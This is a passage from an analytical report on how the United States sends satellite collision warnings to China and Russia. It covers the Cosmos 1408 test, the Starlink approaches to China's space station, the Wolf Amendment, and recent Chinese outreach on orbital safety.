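In practice, the civil and military talks were not strictly separate. Defense Daily reported that both countries' defence ministries sent people to the first civil meeting. The second included the Pentagon, the head of NASA and China's space agency, and its topics included debris and spaceflight safety, according to the U.S. State Department's *The Second Meeting of the U.S.-China Space Dialogue* (2016).

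The May 2016 meeting was the first at which the two governments discussed military space as a separate subject, according to USC's *US, China Will Meet This Year to Talk Space Debris*. Rose, who co-chaired it, called the exchange very "frank". It covered each country's space policies and ways to limit debris and prevent collisions. Although China had never explained its 2007 test, it negotiated and agreed to a fact sheet, published by the White House that September, stating that the creation of space debris "can seriously affect all nations".

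The security talks lapsed after their second meeting, in December 2016. Writing in 2020, Rose found no public sign that they had continued, although a senior State Department official had gone to Beijing in June 2019 to discuss space security and other matters. Rose blamed the Trump administration for largely neglecting the subject. As a former Obama official, he was judging his successors, but the dates support his criticism. The civil dialogue lasted a little longer, meeting in November 2017, and the two sides later agreed to meet again in spring 2020.

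The 18th Space Control Squadron kept sending warnings after the talks ended, so the practice evidently did not depend on good relations. The talks might have helped more with what the squadron needed in return, such as notice of Chinese manoeuvres and a contact to telephone.

### What came back

Payload's *US Urges Open Comms With Beijing in Orbit* reports what Lieutenant General John Shaw, the deputy commander of US Space Command, told a conference on space sustainability in 2023. He said that "a couple" of Chinese email addresses were registered with Space-Track and that the Americans wrote to them when a Chinese satellite had a conjunction, but "we never get a response."

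So China had at least registered on Space-Track, which the 2014 agreement had left for further discussion. General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, told the Senate in March 2026 that China had over 1,300 active satellites, 667 per cent more than in 2015, according to the War Department's *Leaders Say Nuclear Forces, Space Domain Paramount to National Security* (2026). That implies about 170 in 2015, the year the link opened. A couple of addresses is very few for a fleet that has grown so much. If all the warnings still go to one or two inboxes, somebody in Beijing has to sort them and forward them to the right controllers, which may have brought back some of the delay that China wanted to remove.

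Silence matters less when the other object is debris, because debris can't manoeuvre and the Chinese operator can dodge it without telling anyone. If the other object is a working American satellite, both operators may manoeuvre, and unless each knows the other's plans, they could put their satellites back on a collision course.

Whiting was more positive in April 2024, when he told reporters at a conference in Colorado that the Americans had "heard proactively from the Chinese twice" about space safety in the previous six months or so. He said that Space Command did not always hear back when it sent information to China, a milder complaint than Shaw's "never". He wanted a "regular path" for sharing safety data, and Defense One's *US-China mil-to-mil thaw reaches space* (2024) reports that he compared it to how the United States had communicated with the Soviet Union during the Cold War.

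Whiting did not disclose what the two Chinese messages were about, and Breaking Defense's *China has reached out to US on orbital safety amid thawing comms* (2024) could not establish when they had arrived. In August he said that the Chinese had "given us a few notifications back" a couple of times over the last year, probably counting some of the same messages. His remarks indicate only that China got in touch first about safety at least twice, and that some of what it sent was a notification of some kind. Whether the messages came through the 2015 link is unclear.

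The timing suggests a political cause. China broke off military talks with the United States in 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The two countries resumed the talks at the end of 2023, and both messages came around that time. If Beijing was using safety messages partly to show goodwill, it could stop sending them when relations worsened again.

China was also selective about what it reported. In August 2024 the upper stage of a Long March 6A rocket broke up after releasing the first 18 satellites of a planned rival to Starlink. Whiting said the breakup left more than 300 pieces of debris, and that another Chinese launch less than two years earlier had left over 500. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he hoped that next time the United States would not first learn of the debris from its own sensors. An operator whose rocket has broken up usually has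 better information about the breakup than anyone else, and other operators need that information within hours.

In October 2025 China's space agency wrote to NASA about a possible collision, but both are civil agencies. In his 2026 speeches, Whiting discussed China mainly as a military threat. At a conference in April he argued that Chinese progress in refuelling satellites in orbit had "intensified" the need for a manoeuvre warfare strategy, and that American spacecraft can't be predictable, according to Defense Daily's *U.S. Space Command Chief Outlines Need For Maneuver Warfare Strategy* (2026). Novelly (2026) reported in *Space Command says it needs to 'shoot, move and communicate' in orbit* that in August Whiting, as outgoing commander, used his final speech at a symposium in Alabama to set out what the military needs to keep pace with China.

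Manoeuvre warfare would make collision warnings harder to produce. The more often American and Chinese military satellites move without notice, the less either country can trust forecasts involving them.

### Whether Chinese operators act on the warnings

The evidence that Chinese operators have moved satellites because of American warnings is thin and indirect. Cheng mentioned Chinese press stories about satellites avoiding collisions, but he couldn't tell whether the operators had used Chinese data, American data, another source or a mixture. Rose's 2011 count of manoeuvres wasn't broken down by country.

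Chinese operators have had reason to move their satellites. Rose wrote in 2020 that debris from the 2007 test had come close to China's own satellites on hundreds of occasions over the previous several years. The request itself is still the best sign that the operators used the warnings, because people who ignored them would have had little reason to complain that they came late. But the request is twelve years old. It shows that somebody in China wanted the warnings in 2014, but it doesn't show that controllers rely on them today.

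The US military could find out more even without replies, because it tracks the satellites that it warns. It could compare how often Chinese satellites change orbit in the last two or three days before a dangerous approach with how often they do so at other times. A clear rise would show that the operators were moving to avoid collisions, but not whose data they had used, since China could have predicted the same approach itself. To tell whether they had used the American warnings, analysts would need cases in which only the Americans were likely to have seen the debris.

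### What China can track for itself

Such cases are becoming rarer. *The PLA's New Base for SSA* (2023), from the US Department of the Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, reports that the Chinese military has created a dedicated space-tracking organisation, Base 37, with sites in Xinjiang, Yunnan, Qinghai and several other parts of the country. A Chinese military textbook from 2020 lists forecasts for China's own spacecraft and "intelligence support for command and control" among the purposes of tracking, and American tracking has the same two purposes.

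China can follow American military satellites in high orbits too. *China Can Track GSSAP* (Burke 2024) describes a Chinese-language article that listed close approaches between Chinese satellites and GSSAP, a group of American surveillance satellites that inspect other spacecraft in the geosynchronous belt. The article also included a simulation of what one of the American cameras would see at various distances.

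Geography is the main limit on China's satellite tracking. A satellite in low Earth orbit circles the Earth in about 100 minutes while the Earth turns beneath it, so sensors inside one country can detect it on only some of its orbits. The estimate of its orbit becomes less accurate between sightings. Unlike the United States, China has no access to a global radar network. The China Aerospace Studies Institute's *China's Commercial SSA Company and "TLE Localization"* reports that China compensates with sensors on satellites and with ground telescopes adapted to low orbits.

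More of these space sensors are planned. In November 2025, Geovis Insighter Technology announced Star Eye, a constellation of 156 satellites that is meant to track spacecraft and debris in real time and issue collision warnings. Yicai Global's *China to Launch 'Star Eye' Satellite Network for Space Debris Warnings* reported that launches were due to start in the first half of 2026. *China plans 'orbital guardian,' a 156-satellite safeguard for space* (2025), from the state broadcaster CGTN, also described the constellation as a way to avoid collisions. A constellation of that size takes years to build.

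Good tracking does not help if operators stop checking too soon. In December 2025, one of nine satellites from a Chinese rocket passed about 200 m from a Starlink satellite. The launch company, CAS Space, replied that it used a ground-based tracking system to choose launch times that avoided known objects. It said the approach happened almost 48 hours after the rocket released its satellites, according to Thubron (2025), in *SpaceX says a near-collision with Chinese satellite shows how crowded orbit has become*. By then the company regarded its mission as over. As far as SpaceX knew, the satellites' operators had not coordinated with it.

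Another Chinese company wants to replace the American data altogether. The China Aerospace Studies Institute describes its commercial service, which combines a data library with collision warnings. The company aims by 2028 to "localize" the two-line element, the format in which the US military publishes its orbits. Since it has set this target, it presumably still uses the American data. If it succeeds, Chinese operators will have a warning system that doesn't depend on the United States.

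The Chinese system could already serve them better in one respect. The institute says China's catalogue includes the classified American satellites that the US military leaves out of its Space-Track messages.

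## Warnings to Russia before and after its 2021 missile test

### The channel to Moscow

Defense News reported that Russia was still getting its warnings through the State Department and its Russian counterpart at the end of 2014, when China was about to get them directly. This order seems surprising, since the United States had talked to Moscow about space for decades and had sent 252 notices to Russia in 2010–11, compared with 147 to China.

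Russia, unlike China, may never have asked. A request in 2014 would also have come at a bad time, because Russia annexed Crimea that March and Congress responded by restricting the Pentagon's spending on military cooperation with Moscow.

Direct contact between operators was still only an aim in 2020. That July, American and Russian officials were due to meet in Vienna for the Space Security Exchange, which the State Department (2020) called a "resumed channel". The Arms Control Association's *Russia Tests ASAT Weapon, U.S. Says* lists "operator-to-operator engagement" among the possible goals. Officials would hardly have named that as a goal if the two countries' satellite controllers had already been in regular touch. (The State Department also said that it had met China three times in a parallel exchange. The visit to Beijing in June 2019 was therefore probably a third round of the security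 talks, which Rose thought had lapsed.)

The best description of the channel comes from a Senate hearing in May 2021. Mark Kelly, a senator and former astronaut, asked whether the military always warned adversaries about approaching debris. General David Thompson of the Space Force said that the 18th Space Control Squadron warned them whenever it knew of a close approach. John Hill, the Pentagon's acting head of space policy, added that two countries "often don't pick up the phone or answer the email", and later named them as China and Russia. Kelly had assumed that the Pentagon had a direct line to a Russian agency. Hill replied that it had "established communications in some circumstances", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, but didn't say with which of the two countries. Otherwise, he said, the Americans had to use diplomatic channels, "a much more complicated process".

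Hill's complaint suggests that by 2021 the Americans had phone numbers and email addresses to try in China and Russia, and that they went back to the diplomats when nobody answered. So Russia may have had a direct channel by then, but it had not replaced the diplomatic one.

During the war in Syria, the US and Russian armed forces kept a line of communication open to avoid miscalculations. General Shaw of US Space Command cited it in Payload in 2023 as proof that countries on bad terms can still talk about safety.

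### Russia's own warnings

Russia also has a civil warning system, called ASPOS OKP. Igor Bakaras runs the information and analysis centre at TsNIIMash, a research institute of the Russian space agency Roscosmos. He told the news agency TASS in 2021 that the system produced three to ten messages a day about dangerous approaches to the Russian satellites it protects. Orbiter.ch Space News (2021), a blog that reprinted the interview, also reports him saying that controllers rarely need to change a satellite's orbit.

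Three to ten dangerous approaches a day is about 1,100 to 3,650 a year, several times the number of American notices in 2010–11. The figures are ten years apart and Bakaras did not give his criteria for a dangerous approach, so they don't establish which country's system finds more. His figure shows that Russian controllers, like Chinese ones, have a source of warnings besides the United States, so a manoeuvre would not prove that they had used American data.

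It is much less clear how much of low Earth orbit Russia can watch. Silverstein (2023) notes in *Promoting International Cooperation to Avoid Collisions Between Satellites* that many of the radars used to track satellites were built to track ballistic missiles. Russia inherited a large set of missile-warning radars from the Soviet Union. Its territory spans eleven time zones, so it can probably follow a satellite for more of each day than China can from its own soil. But it presumably still has long gaps in coverage when a satellite is over the Americas or the southern oceans, and American data would help it most during those gaps.

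### The destruction of Cosmos 1408

Early on 15 November 2021, universal time, Russia destroyed Cosmos 1408, a dead Soviet satellite, with a ground-launched missile. The satellite had collected radio and radar signals and weighed 1,750 kg, about twice as much as Fengyun-1C. The Soviet Union had launched it in 1982 to an altitude of about 650 km, and by 2021 drag had lowered its orbit to between 465 and 490 km.

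The Americans had seen signs that a test was coming. Shaw said in 2023 that he had been wrong to expect an "offset test", in which the missile deliberately passes to one side of the target and leaves no debris. He had thought Russia would choose one because it saw itself as the senior spacefaring nation.

The squadron identified more than 1,500 trackable fragments shortly after the test and had catalogued 1,604 by 7 March 2022, according to NASA. This was much faster than in 2007, when the catalogue took six months to reach 1,967 pieces of Fengyun-1C. Deshaun Hutchinson, an analyst in the squadron, credited the speed to a team that had been reassigned to the debris from its usual work of tracking the deployment of large constellations such as Starlink.

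The International Space Station was orbiting at about 420 km, some 60 km below the explosion. Seven people were on board, four from NASA, one from the European Space Agency and two from Roscosmos, according to the website Orbital Radar. They took shelter in the docked Dragon and Soyuz spacecraft, which could have carried them back to Earth if debris had punctured the station.

Collision warnings could not have protected the International Space Station reliably on the day of the test. Analysts need each object's orbit to predict a close approach, but in the first hours after a breakup they know the orbits of few fragments. Even later, many of the dangerous pieces are too small to catalogue. NASA calculates that a 1 cm fragment can penetrate the station's best-protected modules and a 3 mm fragment can penetrate the less protected ones. The test produced roughly 60,000 fragments larger than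 1 cm.

The danger fell as the cloud spread out, but NASA found that it settled at about twice the level before the test. Some fragments were in elongated orbits that dipped to the station's height, and drag would eventually bring the rest down through it. By July 2022 the squadrons had sent 560 notices of approaches between the station and Cosmos 1408 debris. SpaceNews reported that NASA had begun to plan a manoeuvre in 15 of these cases and had moved the station once because of the debris.

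The debris also added to the work of warning other satellite operators. By September 2022 the 19th Space Defense Squadron was generating about 300,000 conjunction messages a day, 53,000 of which involved a piece of Cosmos 1408.

The debris came down faster than expected. In March 2022, NASA forecast that more than 90 per cent would re-enter within five years. By that August, 1,122 of the 1,783 tracked pieces had gone, although Hutchinson thought the last would stay up until about 2033. By June 2023, 19 months after the test, 91 per cent of the catalogued pieces had fallen, according to NASA's count. Rising solar activity was probably the main reason. It heats the upper atmosphere and makes it expand, which increases the density ρ in the drag formula at any given height.

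Russia chose a low target. This spared other countries decades of debris like that left by China's test at 850 km, but it also put the explosion just above the International Space Station.

In U.S. Space Command's *Russian Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Test Creates Significant, Long-Lasting Space Debris*, General James Dickinson, then the command's head, said that such tests "pose a threat to all nations". Russia was among them, with two cosmonauts on the International Space Station, which it helped to run. Russian planners must have known where the station was. They may have thought the risk to the crew small, and nobody was hurt. Even so, Russia knowingly exposed its own people to debris for a weapons test, so a state's own exposure may not stop it from making debris. Russia may still care about avoiding accidental collisions, since they benefit nobody, whereas the test demonstrated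 a weapon.

### Warnings in wartime

Russia invaded Ukraine three months later, and the United States broke off direct talks with Russia about space. Eric Desautels, a State Department official, saw "no need for those discussions" while Russia was fighting the Ukrainians, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russia’s Ukraine invasion has escalated a brewing battle over space*.

The warnings continued during the war. In April 2024, more than two years after it began, General Whiting said that the United States regularly notified other countries, including China and Russia, when one of their satellites was at risk of a collision. Defense One reported the remark as an aside in his comments on China. He did not say how many warnings there had been or how they were sent.

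The restrictions that Congress imposed after Russia annexed Crimea evidently did not prevent these warnings. They concern military cooperation, which a warning does not require, because the squadron can send one without a meeting, an agreement or a reply. Government lawyers may have read the restrictions as narrowly as they perhaps read section 2274.

Whiting's remark does not cover 2025 or 2026. Judging by how the system works, the warnings have probably continued. The squadron's software screens satellites for conjunctions regardless of who owns them, so someone would have to decide to leave the Russians out.

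There is little public information on what Russia does with the warnings. There is no public figure for Russian replies, no known case of a Russian operator moving a satellite because of an American message, and no statement that Russia got in touch first, as Whiting said China had done twice. The most specific evidence is Hill's testimony that the Russians often did not answer, but he was talking about China as well. Bakaras said that Russian satellites seldom change orbit, but he was describing Russia's own warnings.

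The space station is a partial exception. On 10 November 2021, five days before the Russian test, a Progress, a Russian cargo ship docked to the station, moved it away from a fragment of Fengyun-1C that the American network had tracked. On 3 December a Progress moved it again to avoid a piece of an American rocket stage that had exploded in 1996. So Russian spacecraft do maneuver in response to American tracking data when both countries have crew on board and their controllers work together every day. This is weak evidence of how Russia handles emailed warnings about its military satellites.

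### Two satellites that nobody could move

On 28 February 2024 NASA's TIMED satellite nearly collided with Cosmos 2221, a dead Russian spy satellite, at an altitude of about 600 km. TIMED had been studying the upper atmosphere since 2001 and was still working. NASA (2024) announced beforehand that the Defense Department was watching the approach and that neither spacecraft could manoeuvre.

LeoLabs, a company that tracks objects in orbit, made the first estimate of the miss. It put the distance at less than 20 m and the chance of a collision at 3 to 8 per cent, Via Satellite (2024) reported. That chance is 300 to 800 times the 1 in 10,000 at which operators generally move a satellite. Pam Melroy, NASA's deputy administrator, later said further analysis had put the distance at under 10 m, according to Space.com's *NASA satellite's 'shocking' space junk near-miss was even closer than thought*.

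The formula from the first section gives a rough idea of the tracking accuracy. With the default radius of 5 m for each satellite and a predicted miss of 20 m, a position error of about 20 m on each axis gives a collision probability of nearly 8 per cent, and an error of about 37 m gives 3 per cent. LeoLabs may have used other sizes, but its errors were probably in the tens of metres, which is small for two objects passing each other at several kilometres per second. The escape was narrow, since two spheres of the default size collide if their centres pass within 10 m of each other.

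Neither operator could use this precision because neither satellite could manoeuvre. If one had been able to, a day's notice and a velocity change of a few millimetres per second would have been enough to avoid the danger. NASA emailed reporters about the approach in the middle of the night. Melroy called it "shocking personally, and for all of us at NASA", in The Space Review's *NASA's strategy for space sustainability*.

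The forecast could still have given controllers time to prepare the station's crew and get radars ready to look for fragments. A person familiar with the matter told Payload that a collision would have sent the crew to shelter in the Dragon and Soyuz again. Payload also cited a LeoLabs model in which the collision could have increased the debris in low Earth orbit by 50 per cent.

LeoLabs counted this as the sixth time in two years that two objects that could not manoeuvre had come so close. In April 2021 a European tracking service predicted a one-in-five chance that a dead weather satellite would hit a spent rocket stage. Other analysts put the chance at one in fifty. Silverstein notes that observers could do little except wait. He argues that the remedy is to remove dead objects and leave fewer in orbit, which takes years of work before anyone predicts a collision.

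A working satellite can also be lost if no one predicts the collision. In 2021 the 18th Space Control Squadron identified a collision between the Chinese satellite Yunhai 1-02 and a small piece of debris from an earlier Russian launch. According to Silverstein, it was the fifth confirmed collision between catalogued objects, and the cause of the satellite's breakup had been unknown until then. It is unclear whether Yunhai 1-02 could have dodged the debris. Both objects were in the catalogue, but analysts worked out what had happened only afterwards.

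### Close approaches on purpose

A collision warning is also pointless if the operator has deliberately brought the satellites close together. Russia launched Cosmos 2558 in 2022, and it has shadowed an American satellite, USA 326, ever since. In June 2025 it released a smaller spacecraft that moved even closer to USA 326. DeAnna Burt, then the Space Force's chief operations officer, said the Americans had worried that it might be a weapon, but it turned out to be there for surveillance. After she retired, RFE/RL interviewed her for *Matryoshka Satellites, Robotic Arms* (2026), which notes that the manoeuvre also carried a risk of collision.

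The Russian controllers knew where their satellite was going, so they would have learned little from an American message except how well the United States could track it.

*‘The West can’t stop me’* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the United States publicly accused Russia at the United Nations of deliberately moving a military satellite "dangerously" close to an American-registered one, which is believed to serve Ukraine.

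## Starlink, the Chinese space station and China's first message to NASA

On 3 December 2021, China's Permanent Mission to the United Nations complained to the Secretary-General that satellites from Starlink, the internet constellation of the American company SpaceX, had twice forced China's new space station to move (*Information furnished in conformity with the Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities*, 2021). The United States complained to the United Nations about a Russian satellite almost five years later.

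### The two approaches in 2021

The Chinese space station was orbiting at about 390 km with astronauts on board. Starlink-1095 had flown at about 555 km for over a year, but between 16 May and 24 June 2021 it came down to about 382 km. On 1 July the station moved out of the satellite's way. On 21 October Starlink-2305 approached while it was changing its orbit. The Chinese controllers did not know its "manoeuvre strategy" and could not judge the errors in its predicted path, so they moved the station again.

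China cited two articles of the Outer Space Treaty, the main treaty on space. Article V requires states to report "immediately" any phenomenon in space that could endanger astronauts. Article VI makes each state responsible for what its companies do there. China didn't allege a breach outright, but by quoting Article VI it treated the US government as responsible for SpaceX's conduct. China's own report came five months after the first approach and six weeks after the second, so it was not immediate.

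The astronomer Jonathan McDowell, quoted in The Space Review's *The Starlink-China Space Station near-collision*, checked the public orbits and confirmed both approaches. In July the station manoeuvred about three and a half hours before a pass that would otherwise have been within a kilometre or so. The Starlink satellite seems to have made a small avoidance burn at around the same time, apparently without either operator telling the other. In October the station manoeuvred almost 19 hours before a predicted pass of under 1 km, and the Starlink satellite does not appear to have dodged.

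### Who decides what counts as an emergency

The Permanent Mission of the United States to the United Nations replied in *Note verbale datée du 28 janvier 2022* that US Space Command had not found a significant probability of collision in either case. The mission said that neither approach met the emergency criteria, so no notice was due. If one had, the United States would have written directly to China's designated contact under an arrangement the mission dated to November 2014. The mission also said it knew of no attempt by China to contact Space Command, SpaceX or any other American body before going to the UN. According to Breaking Defense (2022), the United States urged all countries, especially those with astronauts in orbit, to keep their contact details up to date.

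The Space Review found it hard to reconcile the American reply with McDowell's figure of under 1 km. However, under the military's 2010 criteria, an object triggered a notice only if it came within 1 km overall and within 200 m in height. If those limits still applied, a Starlink could have passed 500 m above the station without triggering one. McDowell also used the public orbits, which are less accurate.

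The Americans had some reason to expect Starlink satellites to keep clear of the Chinese station. In August 2021 SpaceX told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the satellites' licensing agency, that its satellites assessed collision risks and planned manoeuvres automatically. It said that by default it took responsibility for moving them when another operator's satellite was involved. That November, Bill Gerstenmaier, a SpaceX vice president, said the company checked for approaches to the station and passed the information to the State Department, "but I don't know what happens after."

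China's foreign ministry answered in February 2022. Its spokesman, Zhao Lijian, said the United States was in no position to set the threshold for an emergency unilaterally, according to Xinhua's *China hits back at US after satellite near-misses* (2022). He said the Starlinks had been manoeuvring on an undisclosed course and the astronauts had faced a real threat. He also cited Article IX of the treaty, under which states must act with "due regard" for each other's interests in space.

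NASA's practice on the International Space Station supports his argument. Its controllers consider a manoeuvre if an object may enter an imaginary box around the station. According to The Space Review, the box is 4 km deep and 50 km long and wide. By McDowell's figures, both Starlink satellites would have come well inside such a box around the Chinese station. An object in the box only starts a discussion, so it isn't equivalent to an emergency notice. But American controllers would have had that discussion if their own crew had been involved, and China was told there had been nothing to report.

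The Americans were probably right that a collision was unlikely, but China was still right to move its station, because a collision probability depends on what the person calculating it knows. SpaceX knew where its satellites were going, while the Chinese controllers had to allow for every path that a manoeuvring Starlink might take. A warning threshold based on American data could not protect them from that uncertainty unless the Americans also told them when the risk was low. A routine message, sent when the risk was well below the emergency threshold, might have made both of the station's manoeuvres unnecessary.

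The two governments also disagreed about whether China had tried to make contact. Zhao said Chinese authorities had emailed the American side several times and received no reply. Both accounts could be true if the emails went to an address that nobody checked. American generals later complained of getting no replies from China.

China's one practical concession was to publish the station's orbit every day, in the simplified format that the US military uses for public orbits. Its human spaceflight office announced on 12 February 2022 that it had started doing so. Zhao offered to set up a long-term channel with the United States, but the dispute was never resolved. China brought up the 2021 approaches again at an informal meeting of the UN Security Council, which SatNews reported in January 2026. Its representative complained that Starlink "gobbles up frequency and orbital resources", according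 to China in Space's *China Lodges Informal Complaint Against Starlink, U.S. Commercial Satellite Constellations*.

### What the Wolf Amendment forbids

Congress has restricted NASA's dealings with China since 2011, when Representative Frank Wolf, who chaired the subcommittee that funds NASA, added the restriction to the subcommittee's annual spending bill. Congress has renewed it ever since. According to *Should the Wolf Amendment Be Repealed?* (Hart, Cheng and Weeden, 2025), the restriction bars NASA from spending money to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way with China", including with Chinese-owned companies. It also covers the White House science office and the National Space Council.

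The Wolf Amendment restricts NASA's contact with China but allows it to talk to Chinese officials at multilateral meetings. For bilateral contact, NASA must certify that there is no risk of passing on sensitive technology or data and that nobody involved has been determined by the United States to have violated human rights. The FBI reviews the certification, and NASA must notify Congress at least 30 days in advance, SpaceNews reported in 2021.

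None of this applies to the armed forces. Dean Cheng, who wants to keep the amendment, cites the military's collision warnings to China as an example of contact it still allows. A separate rule for the Pentagon, from Congress's defence bill for 2000, forbids contacts with the Chinese military that might cause "inappropriate exposure" in twelve operational areas. Evidently that rule doesn't cover the warnings either. The armed forces can therefore email China about a collision within hours, while NASA is supposed to give Congress a month's notice.

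A month's wait is too long when the software predicts a collision only five days ahead. Yet for years NASA sent China notices about close approaches between their satellites. SatNews attributes this to a "space safety" exception in the amendment, but Hart and colleagues describe no such exception. NASA may have obtained a general certification in advance, or its lawyers may not have counted a notice alone as coordination.

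NASA did go through the formal procedure in 2021, for a spacecraft orbiting Mars. China's Tianwen-1 arrived there on 10 February and spent the following weeks changing its orbit. The US military's radars cannot track a spacecraft at Mars, so NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory relies on other agencies' data to predict close approaches there. It had data for the European and Indian orbiters but not for the Chinese one. On 23 March Steve Jurczyk, NASA's acting head, said that China had supplied Tianwen-1's ephemeris. NASA called this a "limited exchange" and would not say whether it was sending China any warnings in return.

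### China writes first

On 1 October 2025 the China National Space Administration (CNSA) emailed NASA about a possible collision between two of their satellites. Alvin Drew, NASA's director for space sustainability, described the message the next day at the International Astronautical Congress in Sydney. *China and U.S. take initial steps toward space-traffic coordination* (Werner, 2025) quotes CNSA's recommendation to NASA as "hold still and we'll do the maneuver".

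Drew called it "the first time that has ever happened". Previously, NASA would tell the Chinese that it expected a close approach and would move its own satellite. It often got no reply and could not tell whether they had received the message. This time China found the conjunction, contacted NASA first, and offered to move its own satellite.

The 2025 message was the first of its kind between the two civil space agencies, but General Whiting had said in 2024 that China had already contacted the US military about space safety twice. The message also differed from the Mars exchange, in which the agencies shared orbits to look for conjunctions, because it concerned a particular conjunction and there was little time to deal with it.

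The request to hold still was as useful as the warning, because two maneuvers made at the same time can cancel each other out. Suppose two satellites, each moving at 7.5 km per second, are due to reach the same point at the same time. One controller can lower the risk by delaying a satellite by about 0.13 seconds, which puts it 1 km behind. If the other controller does the same, the satellites again arrive together. Drew said that NASA and the Chinese had once moved at the same time, "and fortunately we missed".

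In Werner's account, Drew didn't say which satellites were involved, how close they would have come, or whether the Chinese one moved as promised. The message also arrived during a conference where Chinese officials were promoting coordination in space, so Beijing may have wanted a success to show. Bian Zhigang, CNSA's deputy head, spoke there of the "very serious challenge" posed by huge constellations, including China's own.

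Other evidence also suggests that Chinese operators had become more willing to talk. Darren McKnight of LeoLabs said at the same congress that the operator of one Chinese constellation had contacted the European operator OneWeb about where its satellites were going, and that the operator of a Chinese constellation had also contacted SpaceX. Two weeks earlier, Western officials and operators at a workshop in Hawaii had reported more contacts with individuals in China about avoiding collisions. Drew concluded that "somebody" in China was now telling operators that they could coordinate.

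China emailed NASA first, while the Wolf Amendment was still in force. Dan Hart, a former space executive, argues that the amendment has nearly eliminated space diplomacy with China and should be repealed. Cheng argues that cooperation results from better relations rather than producing them. The law did not prevent this exchange, which counts against the strongest version of Hart's claim, but the email doesn't show how many other exchanges the law has discouraged.

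In November 2025, China found signs that debris or a micrometeoroid had struck its Shenzhou-20 spacecraft at the station, and brought the crew home in another spacecraft. According to The Space Review's *Revisiting the Wolf Amendment after 15 years*, the incident does not seem to have changed relations between the two space programmes. Cheng said at a debate around that time that the US Space Force was telling China about possible close approaches to its station.

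### The Kinetica-1 near miss

On 12 December 2025, a satellite passed within about 200 m of Starlink-6079, at an altitude of 560 km over the eastern Pacific. It had been in orbit for less than three days. A Kinetica-1 rocket had launched it and eight other satellites from Jiuquan, in north-western China. Six of the nine were Chinese, and the rest were for the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Nepal.

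Michael Nicolls, SpaceX's vice president of Starlink engineering, complained on social media the next day. Thubron reported that he blamed most of the risk in space on "the lack of coordination between satellite operators". Nicolls did not say which of the nine satellites was involved.

CAS Space, the launch company, first defended its choice of launch time, calling its check for known objects "a mandatory procedure", according to IBTimes UK's *Starlink Executive Says China's Satellite Launch Lacked 'Coordination,' Risking Everyone in Space*. It then argued that its mission had ended before the approach, but promised to work with the satellites' operators and called for "re-establishing collaborations" between the two countries' commercial space industries. McDowell thought the response reasonable. Nicolls thanked the company for engaging and hoped for better coordination on future launches,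 according to Jiemian's *Chinese operators respond after SpaceX flags satellite close approach*.

The two companies' accounts are compatible. CAS Space could have checked the rocket's path properly even if nobody was checking the satellites' paths two days later. By then that job belonged to the satellites' operators, who may have been busy getting new spacecraft to work. Tracking networks also need time after a launch to distinguish nine objects and identify each one.

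An explanation from researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Software supports SpaceX. They identified the satellite as an Earth-imaging one and found that its orbital data had appeared just under 14 minutes before the approach. SlashGear's *Starlink Lowers Over 4,000 Satellites Following Near-Miss With China* relays this from the South China Morning Post. It is unclear who issued the data, but it came far too late to be of much use to SpaceX.

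### Did the near miss cause SpaceX to lower its satellites?

On 1 January 2026, less than three weeks after the near miss, Nicolls announced that SpaceX would lower about 4,400 satellites from around 550 km to around 480 km during the year. The same Chinese researchers linked the decision directly to the near miss. They also warned that mistakes in such a large move could cause collisions.

Nicolls gave more general reasons. A failed satellite falls out of orbit sooner from 480 km, and he also expected the chance of a collision to drop. It also seems unlikely that a single satellite would have led SpaceX to plan, in under three weeks, to move almost half its fleet. SpaceX had just reported nearly 149,000 avoidance manoeuvres in six months to the FCC. The near miss may have affected when or how SpaceX presented the plan, but the only evidence that it caused the decision is the timing and the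 researchers' opinion.

SpaceX appears to have finished lowering its satellites ahead of schedule. TecnoAndroid's *SpaceX chiede agli operatori di condividere i dati dei satelliti* reports that by 6 October 2026 the whole active constellation was below 500 km, and that the new V3 satellites would fly at about 350 km. Satellites at 480 km still have to pass through the Chinese station's altitude on their way up and down, as the two satellites in China's complaint were doing. The V3s will fly below the station, so Chinese crews will have to cross their altitude on the way there and back.

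### Why tracking alone is not enough

Nicolls compares well-tracked debris to obstacles on a road, which a driver can see and avoid. A working satellite, however, can change direction after it was last observed. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) made a similar distinction, arguing that operators of working satellites need a more collaborative system.

Tesla Mag's *SpaceX : deux satellites à 134 mètres, les opérateurs mis en cause* summarises two such cases that SpaceX described on 6 October 2026. On 1 October 2025, Starlink-32710 was due to pass about 9 km from another satellite. Four and a half hours before the approach, the other satellite manoeuvred, and the predicted distance fell to 57 m. SpaceX detected the change within an hour and moved its satellite, widening the gap to 1 km.

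The burn need not have been large. If the other satellite moved along its track, the earlier approximation, d ≈ 3 · Δv · t, gives

Δv ≈ 9,000 m / (3 × 16,200 s) ≈ 0.19 m/s

An operator could turn a harmless pass into an emergency in one afternoon by changing a satellite's speed by about 19 cm per second. The US military's trackers pass new orbits to the screening squadron only about every eight hours, so a warning based on those orbits could easily have missed this manoeuvre.

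More accurate radar would not have solved the problem and would only have made a wrong forecast look more certain. Before the burn, the calculated collision probability would have been practically zero, because 9 km is much larger than the usual tracking errors. That calculation would have been correct for a satellite that kept coasting, but the covariance matrix does not account for a controller's planned maneuvers.

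In August 2026, an updated warning reached SpaceX's Starlink-2140 only 30 minutes before a close approach, too late for it to use its engine. It turned its body and solar panels edge-on to the other satellite instead, and the two passed 134 m apart. Turning edge-on reduces the collision probability, which is roughly proportional to the area that the two objects present to each other, but it does not increase the distance between them.

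Over six months SpaceX counted about 164,000 approaches that came less than four hours after an unannounced manoeuvre. SpaceX acknowledged that not all of them were dangerous. But in each case its satellite would have lacked the data to avoid a collision if the manoeuvre had put the two spacecraft on course for one.

SpaceX's complaint is much like China's in 2021, when Chinese controllers could not tell what Starlink-2305 would do next. Starlink satellites have electric engines that can thrust for long periods as they climb or descend, and The Space Review noted that such paths are hard to predict from the standard public orbit data. SpaceX now publishes its satellites' planned paths and updates them every hour. Starlink also runs a 24-hour phone line for other operators, so Chinese controllers in the same position today could check a satellite's planned path and call Starlink about it.

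### What operators share in late 2026

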